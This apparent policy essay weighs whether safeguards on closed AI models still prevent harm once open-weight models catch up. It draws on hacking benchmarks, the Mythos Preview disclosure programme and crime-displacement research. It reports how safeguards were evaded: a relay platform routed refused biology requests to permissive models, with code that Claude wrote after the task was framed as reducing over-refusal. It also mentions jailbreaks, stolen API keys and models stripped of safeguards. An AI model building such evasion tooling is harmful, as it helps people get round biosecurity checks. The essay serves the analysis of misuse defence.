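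*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, concludes that K3 fell short less in hacking knowledge than in the reliability needed to sustain a long operation and recover from setbacks. K3 did well on self-contained tasks and was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a challenge in its suite of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had solved any challenge in that suite. K3 solved nothing in a harder suite, which requires original research into flaws in real systems.

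The Decoder proposed a different explanation for K3's poor results on exploits. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers to them would be scarce in any such training data. Nobody has shown that this is why K3 did badly. If it is, safeguards on closed models delay the arrival of an equivalent open model, a benefit missing from the futility argument.

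Developers can also train the skill directly instead of copying it from a closed model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026). In Z.ai's own tests, the results again varied by task. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

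A later experiment by Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a task that criminals could profit from directly. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the updates reach users, and an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and built exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The test took place under controlled conditions, but Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

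This is strong evidence for the critics on one kind of attack. GLM-5.3 was good enough to turn a Firefox patch into an exploit, even though it was still six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's hacking index. If a closed model refuses to do this, an attacker with $1,000 could get the exploit elsewhere, though perhaps more slowly. The result can't be compared directly with K3's failures in July, because the browsers and test conditions were different.

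### What the closed model would do without its safeguards

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports another comparison, in which the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

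The open model is already more useful to a hacker than the closed one, but only because the closed model's safeguards are working, so this doesn't show that they are pointless. To find out whether the safeguards prevent anything, evaluators have to compare the open model with the closed model with its safeguards removed. AISI and CAISI did this when they tested Kimi K3, by switching off the filters around the American models.

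*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep the two comparisons apart. It estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons or hacking by the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a closed model is right 90% of the time but answers only 5% of dangerous requests, while an open model stripped of its safeguards is right 80% of the time and answers everything. Multiplying accuracy by the share of dangerous requests answered gives an effective capability of 0.045 for the closed model and 0.8 for the open one, so an attacker would choose the open model. If the closed model's developer dropped its safeguards, its effective capability would rise to 0.9. The safeguards therefore deny the attacker only 0.1, which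 is the gap in accuracy between the two models.

An open model's refusals in its original state are a poor guide to what an attacker can get from it. Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from two families of older models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. This increased effective capability more in the larger models, which had more dangerous knowledge to begin with.

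Refusal rates also depend on how testers phrase the requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added publicly available jailbreaks. But the model refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for exploits without stating a criminal aim. An attacker can leave out the criminal aim or use a copy that no longer refuses.

### Biology

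Evidence about biology is thinner, and most of it concerns closed models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released by October 2025, found that the best of them had overtaken biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions about experiments. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

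That experiment measures uplift more directly than any benchmark, but writing feasible instructions is only part of making a biological weapon. A person also has to obtain materials and carry out delicate procedures, and could fail at any point. AISI found that models of the time still struggled to do some design work from start to finish.

Open-weight models may well offer similar help now. The same report put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so open models released in mid-2026 could be about as capable as the closed ones AISI had tested. SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. But AISI warned that the results of its hacking study don't carry over to other abilities, and a model trained without dangerous biology data may be weaker in biology than its general scores suggest. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions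 more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't settle the matter either.

Comparing the best open and closed models of July 2026 for three harms shows why a single verdict of "equivalent" isn't possible.

| Harm | Best open-weight models | Best closed models | What safeguards on the closed models can prevent |
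|---|---|---|---|
| Writing phishing emails | Above the threshold | Above the threshold | Little, unless people give up after a refusal |
| Taking full control of Chrome's V8 | Below it in tests: K3 managed 0 of 41 tasks | Above it: 20 of 41 tasks on average | Most of the harm that the models could add |
| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | Unknown | Unknown, though several developers couldn't rule it out | Possibly a great deal |

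The phishing entry follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's point that any model able to write a convincing business email can also write a phishing email.

Uncertainty about biology favours the critics less than it may seem to. A critic who says that safeguards against biological weapons prevent nothing has to show that open models are as helpful as closed ones for this work, and no published test has shown that. A developer also can't claim that its safeguards are preventing an epidemic, because nobody knows whether any model has crossed the threshold.

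### Could small open models do what Mythos Preview did?

The most contested claim of equivalence concerns Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and said it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic limited access so that defenders could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from its predecessors. But if small open models could already do the same work, limiting access to Mythos would have protected very little.

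AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, argued that such models could do much of that work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, extracted the relevant code and showed it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that providers count to measure use).

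The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, worked it out fully. Another model, Qwen3 32B, correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but labeled the flawed OpenBSD code sound. Fort concluded that ability at computer security is "jagged", with no model best at everything, and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

The Decoder reported the findings under the title *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, and prominent sceptics cited them, including the security expert Bruce Schneier. Others objected that AISLE had removed the hardest part of the job, because Mythos had searched whole programs while AISLE's models received only the few relevant lines. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likened this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding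 it in a haystack. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* added that AISLE's models had received hints about what to look for.

AISLE's follow-up test strengthened the objection. A reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when he showed it the corrected code. AISLE then ran six models three times each on the corrected version, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. This was a demanding test because the corrected code closely resembled the flawed code. But even a model that wrongly flagged only one sound function in ten would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a program with 10,000 functions, and someone would have to check them all.

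*Needles and haystacks*, by the security company Semgrep, repeated the exercise with less help. Semgrep gave the models the entire file that contained the OpenBSD flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. None of the five models produced a completely correct answer. Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counted as open-source, came closest. It picked out the right function in all eight attempts, but named it as the main problem only once. The leading generally available closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, also failed. Semgrep did not test Mythos. Its test was also still easier than searching a whole operating system, because the models were given the right file.

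A model that can find a flaw may not be able to exploit it. Fort acknowledged that AISLE hadn't shown that open models could discover and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own. When AISLE asked the models how to fit a large attack into a small space in memory, none came up with the solution Mythos had used. Several suggested plausible-looking alternatives, but AISLE didn't run them.

Fort's point about systems still supports the critics, because attackers can build systems too. A skilled team could use a cheap model to scan every function in a program, test each suspected flaw automatically and discard the false alarms. For such a team, the choice of model may matter less than the quality of its tools.

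Two tests of GLM-5.2 support this. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) summed them up as showing that the model was on a par with leading American ones, but eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives more revealing detail. Semgrep, a security company, tested how well models detect a common flaw that lets one user open another's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while two set-ups that used Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. In a test by another security company, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and tied with some closed models, while Claude Opus solved 35 with the help of Graphistry's software.

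A professional group that writes its own tools may therefore lose little by using an open model to look for flaws of this kind. Someone who needs the model to find a flaw, confirm it and build the exploit on its own would lose much more, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 fell furthest behind on long, unaided work of that kind.

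## What a lead of a few months protects

In tests during 2026, the best closed models could carry out some attacks that no open-weight model could, such as taking full control of Chrome's V8. Supporters of safeguards can therefore concede that refusals may achieve little once an open-weight model gives the same help, and still argue that refusals are justified because they deny attackers the help that open models can't give yet. But open models catch up within months, so this argument works only if a delay of a few months is worth having.

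### How the increment moves

Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can carry out a certain attack, and an open-weight model matches it in July. From July, the closed model's refusals to help with that attack prevent little. But if the same company released a stronger model in May, and open models don't match that one until November, its safeguards matter from May to November. By then the company may have released another. If this pattern continues, there is always a closed model worth guarding, although the safeguards on each one matter for only six months.

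*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this pattern tends to continue. In its model, performance depends on how much a developer spends on computing power for training and how efficiently that money turns into performance. Better chips and training methods improve this efficiency over time, so any given level of performance becomes cheaper and more developers can reach it. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements also let the biggest spenders buy more performance than before, so they stay ahead and usually encounter dangerous new abilities first.

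The model also implies that the reply fails for tasks with a ceiling, beyond which better AI is no more useful. By the early 2000s, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so later developers had little room to improve on them. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, they can't pull further ahead, and everyone else catches up. Writing phishing emails may also have a ceiling, since a slightly better-written email may not fool more people. For such harms, the frontier increment has probably disappeared permanently.

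Even where no ceiling exists, safeguards on closed models can only postpone a particular harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of ability. The most capable models will always be expensive to train, so governments can keep track of who is building them. But helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching that level falls quickly once one company has done it. Toner estimates that a task needing a world-class computing cluster will often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

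### Preparation time

AISI calls the lead a "preparation time", the period in which defenders with access to the most capable closed models can act before the same abilities might become available without the same safeguards. This definition assumes that defenders do have access and that the safeguards keep attackers out in the meantime. If attackers can use a jailbreak to get the closed model's full help, the preparation time is over, however far behind the open models are.

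Before the term was coined, Pilz, Heim and Brown described the idea as a "critical period" between when leading developers discover a harmful ability and when it spreads to malicious or irresponsible people. They wanted governments to require thorough testing and to arrange for developers to share the results, since people can't prepare for an ability they don't know about.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what preparation could involve. They distinguish measures that change what AI systems can do or who can use them, which include safeguards, from adaptation, which reduces the harm once people have the ability to cause it. They compare adaptation to building flood defences in addition to cutting carbon emissions. It can make an attack harder to attempt, less likely to succeed, or less damaging if it does. To protect a power grid, for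 example, a government could improve the detection of intruders, share information about threats between operators, and keep spare equipment and repair plans ready. They argue that societies will need more adaptation as training gets cheaper, because controlling access would eventually mean policing a very large number of small developers.

Toner calls the period an "adaptation buffer" but starts it when people can clearly forecast that a dangerous ability is coming, which may be before any model has it. Delaying the spread of the ability or forecasting it sooner would therefore lengthen the buffer. She opposes trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely, which she expects would become more invasive and less effective as costs fell. But she sees value in companies keeping the strongest models private and open equivalents appearing only later. She also criticises supporters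 of open models who argue only that controls won't work, because the danger remains and someone has to deal with it another way.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on preparation. Suppose attackers with a certain ability carry out one serious attack a month, and open models gain that ability six months after closed ones. Suppose also that the closed models' safeguards stop every attack until then, and that a defence stops every attack once it is finished.

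| Time needed to build the defence | Attacks if the closed model has no safeguards | Attacks with safeguards, if work starts when the closed model appears | Attacks with safeguards, if work starts at the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 36 months | 36 | 30 | 36 |

(In the column without safeguards, attacks and work on the defence both start when the closed model appears.)

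If defenders need four months and start at once, safeguards prevent every attack. If they need three years, safeguards prevent one attack in six. If nobody starts work until the attacks begin, safeguards delay the attacks by six months but prevent none of them.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best evidence so far of how defenders use a lead. Anthropic (2026) announced the scheme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April, with participants including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The public got no access, which is a much stricter measure than refusals and classifiers. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

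Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, said that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison suggests that the restricted model helped defenders more than a generally available one had, although the two versions of Firefox differed.

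Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and progress there has been much slower. The clearest figures cover open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. On 2 November, the disclosure dashboard run by Anthropic (2026) gave these totals:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
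| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws directly to maintainers without outside review, and some of these may be false alarms. The totals cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, so they don't show how much the restricted model contributed.

Almost seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. AISI found that the open models of mid-2026 lagged closed models at hacking by up to seven months. Open models may take longer to match Mythos Preview, because it was an unusually large jump. But if they had matched it in seven months, most of the reported flaws would still have been open to attack.

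Some outsiders doubt even the published totals. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It instead publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that people can later check the details against it.

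Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has compared Anthropic's totals with its list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November he counted only 217 findings marked as fixed, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. In an earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Many of the unpatched flaws may therefore be less urgent than Anthropic's early announcements implied.

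False alarms also take time that maintainers need for real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34, according to Poireault, and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity flaws. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

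Organisations with paid staff have moved faster. Mozilla did so with Firefox, and Anthropic reported that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. But Opus 4.7 was generally available, so the businesses' repairs don't show that restricting Mythos Preview helped.

People who put off installing a patch may be less safe after its release than before, when few people knew about the flaw. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a released patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit. In Epoch AI's experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used Firefox patches in this way. The preparation isn't complete until users have installed the patch, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure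 whether they have.

A longer lead would therefore help open-source software only if maintainers had the capacity to use it. In August, Anthropic put $35 million of model credits into a fund for open-source security, to pay for patching and for automating it, according to TNW (2026). Anthropic also started offering businesses scans of their own code by Mythos 5, a newer model in the same class. As SecurityWeek reported, these customers receive the findings and suggested fixes but not access to the model, so the company can help more defenders without giving attackers access too.

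### When defence takes years

Software is a favourable case because a programmer can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines. Dario Amodei fears that biology will be very different. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that sufficiently capable models could help people "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses" using widely available materials. He argued that defending against such viruses would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. He was replying to the open letter's claim that broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite was at least as likely. But he treated this as a question for tests to settle before a model's release, and he gave no test results.

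Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and acknowledged that China would have to take part for this to work. He didn't conclude that governments should ban open-weight models. He said a ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses. He also proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China and cracking down on companies that copy American models by training on their answers. Both proposals were mainly meant to address his greater fear, that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI.

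If Amodei is right about biology, the 36-month row of the table applies. A six-month lead is too short to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, so it prevents only a small part of the danger. Pilz and colleagues also warn that even a very capable protein-structure prediction model may not easily find a cure for something an attacker made with a weaker one. They advise governments to respond early to abilities that favour attackers this strongly.

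Some biological defences don't depend on knowing which virus an attacker will choose, so work on them can begin before the dangerous model exists. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and having companies that sell custom DNA screen their orders, though she says she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only as a sketch. In 2025 she believed the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Defenders who took that warning seriously have had much longer than six months to prepare.

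On their own, safeguards on closed models are therefore weak protection against biological attacks. They may still be worth keeping for the delay alone, because six fewer months of exposure to an engineered epidemic could save a great many lives. But most of their value depends on whether governments use the delay to build defences, which the companies that run the models can't do for them.

### Waiting for a warning

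The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about preparing in advance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he argues that people hate paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, even excessively, after the first small one. If criminals use open-weight models for hacking, he expects billions of dollars in damage, then a panic and a ban on open weights, long before the internet could collapse.

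Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are bad at it. Among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median death toll is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He imagines someone mailing anthrax with an AI's help and killing two people instead of one, after which the government would "go into panic mode". On this account, society doesn't need to use the lead well, because small attacks will prompt a response before large ones become possible.

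The main weakness, which Alexander himself acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between a small improvement and a huge one. If that interval lasts six months and attempts with AI occur independently, at an average of one a year, the chance of at least one warning is about 39% (1 − e^−0.5). With six attempts a year, it rises to 95%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and thinks hacking alone would get people's attention anyway. Nobody has data that could show whether he is right about the frequency.

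A warning also has to leave enough time to act. Attackers would keep the models they had already downloaded even if open weights were then banned. If an effective defence takes three years to build, starting after the first attack leaves people exposed for those three years. Waiting for a warning suits hacking much better, because each incident does limited damage and software companies can respond quickly.

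Alexander's argument also gives closed models' safeguards a purpose he doesn't mention. The argument depends on dangerous abilities reaching attackers gradually, so that minor incidents come first. Mythos Preview was a sudden jump in ability, and if Anthropic had released it without safeguards in April 2026, attackers would have gained the whole improvement at once. Safeguards that limit attackers to weaker open models for some months make it more likely that any early incidents will be small.

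### What shortens the lead

A company that protects its closed model better may also delay the open-weight model that would match it, because developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. This undermines the futility argument's assumption that an equivalent open model will arrive regardless of what closed developers do. In his July statement, Amodei said that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He didn't think it could put Chinese developers level with American ones, but he thought it could bring them within a few months. If he is right, part of an open model's ability comes from the closed model.

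Safeguards on a closed model could limit what a rival's open-weight model learns from its answers. Monitoring and account bans can stop the rival from collecting answers in bulk, which would slow its progress at everything. Classifiers can keep dangerous answers out of whatever the rival does collect, which is how The Decoder explained Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. Either effect would lower p_o, which in the numerical version of the futility argument is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the open-weight model's help. The safeguards would then protect people even from attackers who had never used the closed model.

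Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Amodei gave no figures for how much time distillation saves, and his company benefits if governments act against rivals who copy its models. Blocking dangerous answers also doesn't stop a rival from teaching its own model the skill directly, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks. So at most, protection against distillation lengthens the lead somewhat.

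Theft could end the lead suddenly. If someone steals a closed model's weights, its safeguards restrain the thief no better than an open-weight model's would. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar case from 2023, when Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company had made it available to researchers on request. A company that relies on its lead to justify its safeguards therefore has to guard the weights at least as carefully as it screens its customers.

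Attackers can also sometimes use closed and open models together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that a guarded strong model and an unguarded weak one can achieve more together than the weak one can alone.

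## Whether blocked attackers switch to open models

When a closed model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can reword the request, try another closed model, download an open-weight one, go ahead without AI or give up. The futility argument assumes that all blocked attackers end up using an open-weight model and lose almost nothing in the process. No published study has followed blocked users to see what they do next. But criminologists have spent decades measuring what offenders do after an easy opportunity disappears, and Anthropic has described a few of its own cases.

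### When an easy crime becomes harder

People raise the same objection to locks and alarms as to AI safeguards. If burglars simply move to the next house, a lock only changes who gets burgled. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention to see how often this happens. Situational crime prevention makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the people who commit them. Of the evaluations, 102 had looked for side effects, many of them in several ways, which gave over 570 separate tests.

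Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests. In 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One reason is that offenders rarely know exactly where a measure applies, so they overestimate its reach. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for American police, breaks down the results by what offenders might have changed.

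| What offenders might change | Tests | Tests that found displacement | Tests that found benefits spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Someone who moves from a closed model to an open one is changing method, and only 11 of the 49 tests for that kind of displacement (22%) found any sign of it. But the 22% is a share of tests, not offenders, so it doesn't estimate how many blocked attackers would switch models. Most offenders may have given up even where a test found displacement, and a few may have changed method unnoticed where a test found none.

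Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare how much crime moved elsewhere with how much the measure prevented. On average, when crime did move, less moved than was prevented. In an earlier study of gates that closed off the alleys behind houses, Kate Bowers and two colleagues found something similar when burglars changed their method. Burglars began to break in through the front more often, though not immediately, and burglary in the area still fell substantially.

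The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that reviewers recorded only whether each study's evidence was consistent with displacement, and that many studies had designs too weak to establish whether displacement occurred. Researchers may also have missed offenders who moved to a district they didn't examine, or to a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

Whether blocked offenders try something else depends on how much they want the result, how well they know the alternatives and how close those alternatives are. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that career criminals are more likely to look for another opportunity, while opportunists are more likely to stop. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. In a 1984 book by the criminologists Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright,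 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another target if something prevented them from committing a burglary. After Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply, and there was no evidence that the fraudsters had taken up other crimes.

### Domestic gas and attacks for hire

Suicide statistics provide some of the strongest evidence that people don't always switch to another method when one is blocked. In the early 1960s, most British homes used gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers then changed to less poisonous gas, and later to natural gas, for reasons unrelated to suicide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides by gas in England and Wales fell from 2,368 in 1963 to 23 in 1975. Total suicides fell from 5,714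 to 3,693 over the same period, while suicide was increasing in most of Europe.

Suicides by other means rose by 324 over the same period, about 14% of the fall in suicides by gas. This is only a rough measure of switching, because the population and medical care also changed. Even so, most people who might have used gas apparently did not turn to other means, though nearly everyone had access to some.

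However, the gas changed in every home, whereas a company that adds safeguards to its closed model changes only its own product. A closer parallel would be a town with two gas suppliers, only one of which removed the poison. A suicidal crisis may also pass within hours, while someone planning an attack may have months to find another tool.

Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks resemble AI services more closely. For a few tens of dollars a month, a customer with no technical skill can order a flood of traffic that knocks a website or a rival gamer offline. If the police seize one site, customers can find another with a quick search. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police operations. After the FBI led a coordinated round of seizures and arrests in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at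 least ten weeks. Seizures of single sites had much briefer effects.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger operation that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites police seized in the first wave returned under new addresses, in a median of one day. But the replacements attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, and attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%. The effect lasted six weeks at most. A second wave of seizures in 2023 made little difference, and every site returned.

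The first wave reduced the number of attacks even though the sites came back almost at once, so customers evidently had trouble switching when they lost track of a familiar service. The trouble was temporary, because they found the new addresses or other sellers. The police had also made customers afraid of arrest, which a refusal from a chatbot may not do.

### Why switching models may be easier

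Switching chatbots takes little effort because they work in much the same way. A user can paste a request that one model refused into another, word for word, and needs no new skill to read the answer. Programs that use a model through an API are often almost as easy to switch. Burglars who change towns, by contrast, have to learn new streets, which is one reason many don't move.

One skilled person can also make it easier for many unskilled people to switch. If someone strips the safeguards from an open model and uploads the result, the people who download it don't have to remove the safeguards themselves.

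The hardware needed for the largest open models makes switching harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that serving and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Z.ai, which publishes some of these models, wrote the framework with the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and has an interest in this conclusion. The argument holds only when attackers have to run the models themselves. Abliteration.ai rents out models with their safeguards removed, and its customers need neither hardware nor expertise.

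Criminological studies also mostly concern common offences such as burglary and shoplifting. They provide little evidence about terrorists, who are few and whose plots researchers can't count before and after a new security measure. A switch to a downloaded model would also be unusually hard to detect, because no provider keeps a record of its use. Finding no evidence that attackers have switched is therefore only weak evidence that they haven't.

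### The relay platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest public account of people switching models after refusals. In May 2026, the company's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that would affect how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. This mosquito-borne virus can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months, and no licensed drug treats it. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

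The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found this combination worrying enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application.

The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, and they worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed their traffic through US computers to get around this restriction, and hid the content with a service that retains no data. Its developers described the scientists as customers who disliked having their requests blocked. To please them, the developers built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

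Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and shared its findings with governments and other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partner services that retained no data.

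The developers then changed the platform so that it sent biology requests to more permissive models. Before introducing the change, they tested it with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also went ahead, and Claude helped edit the written results, which described the changes to the virus as removing biological functions instead of adding them.

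The case supports the critics on how easy it is to switch models. A scientist on the platform didn't have to find another model, learn to use it or even know that Claude would have refused, because the developers had automated the switch. Bans did little more than interrupt the operation. For an organised group with a programmer, switching does seem to take almost no effort.

But it is not clear that anyone switched to an open-weight model. Anthropic refers to "a competitor's model" and later to "other, more permissive models" without identifying them. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, doesn't name them either. If they were closed models with weaker safeguards, the companies that run them could close the gap by tightening their rules, but tighter rules at other companies would make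 no difference if the models were open-weight.

The case also does not establish that the alternatives were as good as Claude. The platform's operator kept creating false identities to get back to Claude, which would have been pointless if a permissive model had done everything equally well. But Claude may have been better only at programming and editing, not at the virology it refused to discuss. Anthropic published nothing about the quality of the answers the scientists got elsewhere.

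Anthropic also does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Their behaviour is good evidence of how professionals with institutional backing respond to refusals, but weaker evidence of how terrorists would, since terrorists may have no programmer and cannot openly hire one.

### Attackers who stay with closed models

Some attackers put more effort into staying with a closed model than downloading an open one would have taken. In other cases Anthropic describes, a lone activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys (the codes that identify paying customers), and a criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude. If these people had thought open-weight models were just as useful, they would have had less reason to take such risks.

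Attackers who chose stolen access to Claude over a rented open model may have done so for money as much as for Claude's ability. With a stolen key, the owner pays for the computing, and criminals can resell the key. It also makes the attacker's activity look like the owner's.

The case of a researcher working on bird flu is a cleaner comparison. When classifiers blocked the work on Claude's stronger models, the researcher continued with its weakest ones for weeks. Open-weight models released by then were probably at least as capable as those weakest models in general, although perhaps not in biology. Criminologists would expect many burglars to stay with a familiar but weaker tool in the same way, and the futility argument doesn't account for this behaviour.

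All of these cases come from one company's investigations of its own users, so they overrepresent people who keep using its models. Anthropic knows that a military researcher in China ran a model on a private network alongside Claude only because the researcher also used Claude. Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it had safeguards. Someone who gave up on Claude after one refusal and switched entirely to a model on a private machine would not appear in the report.

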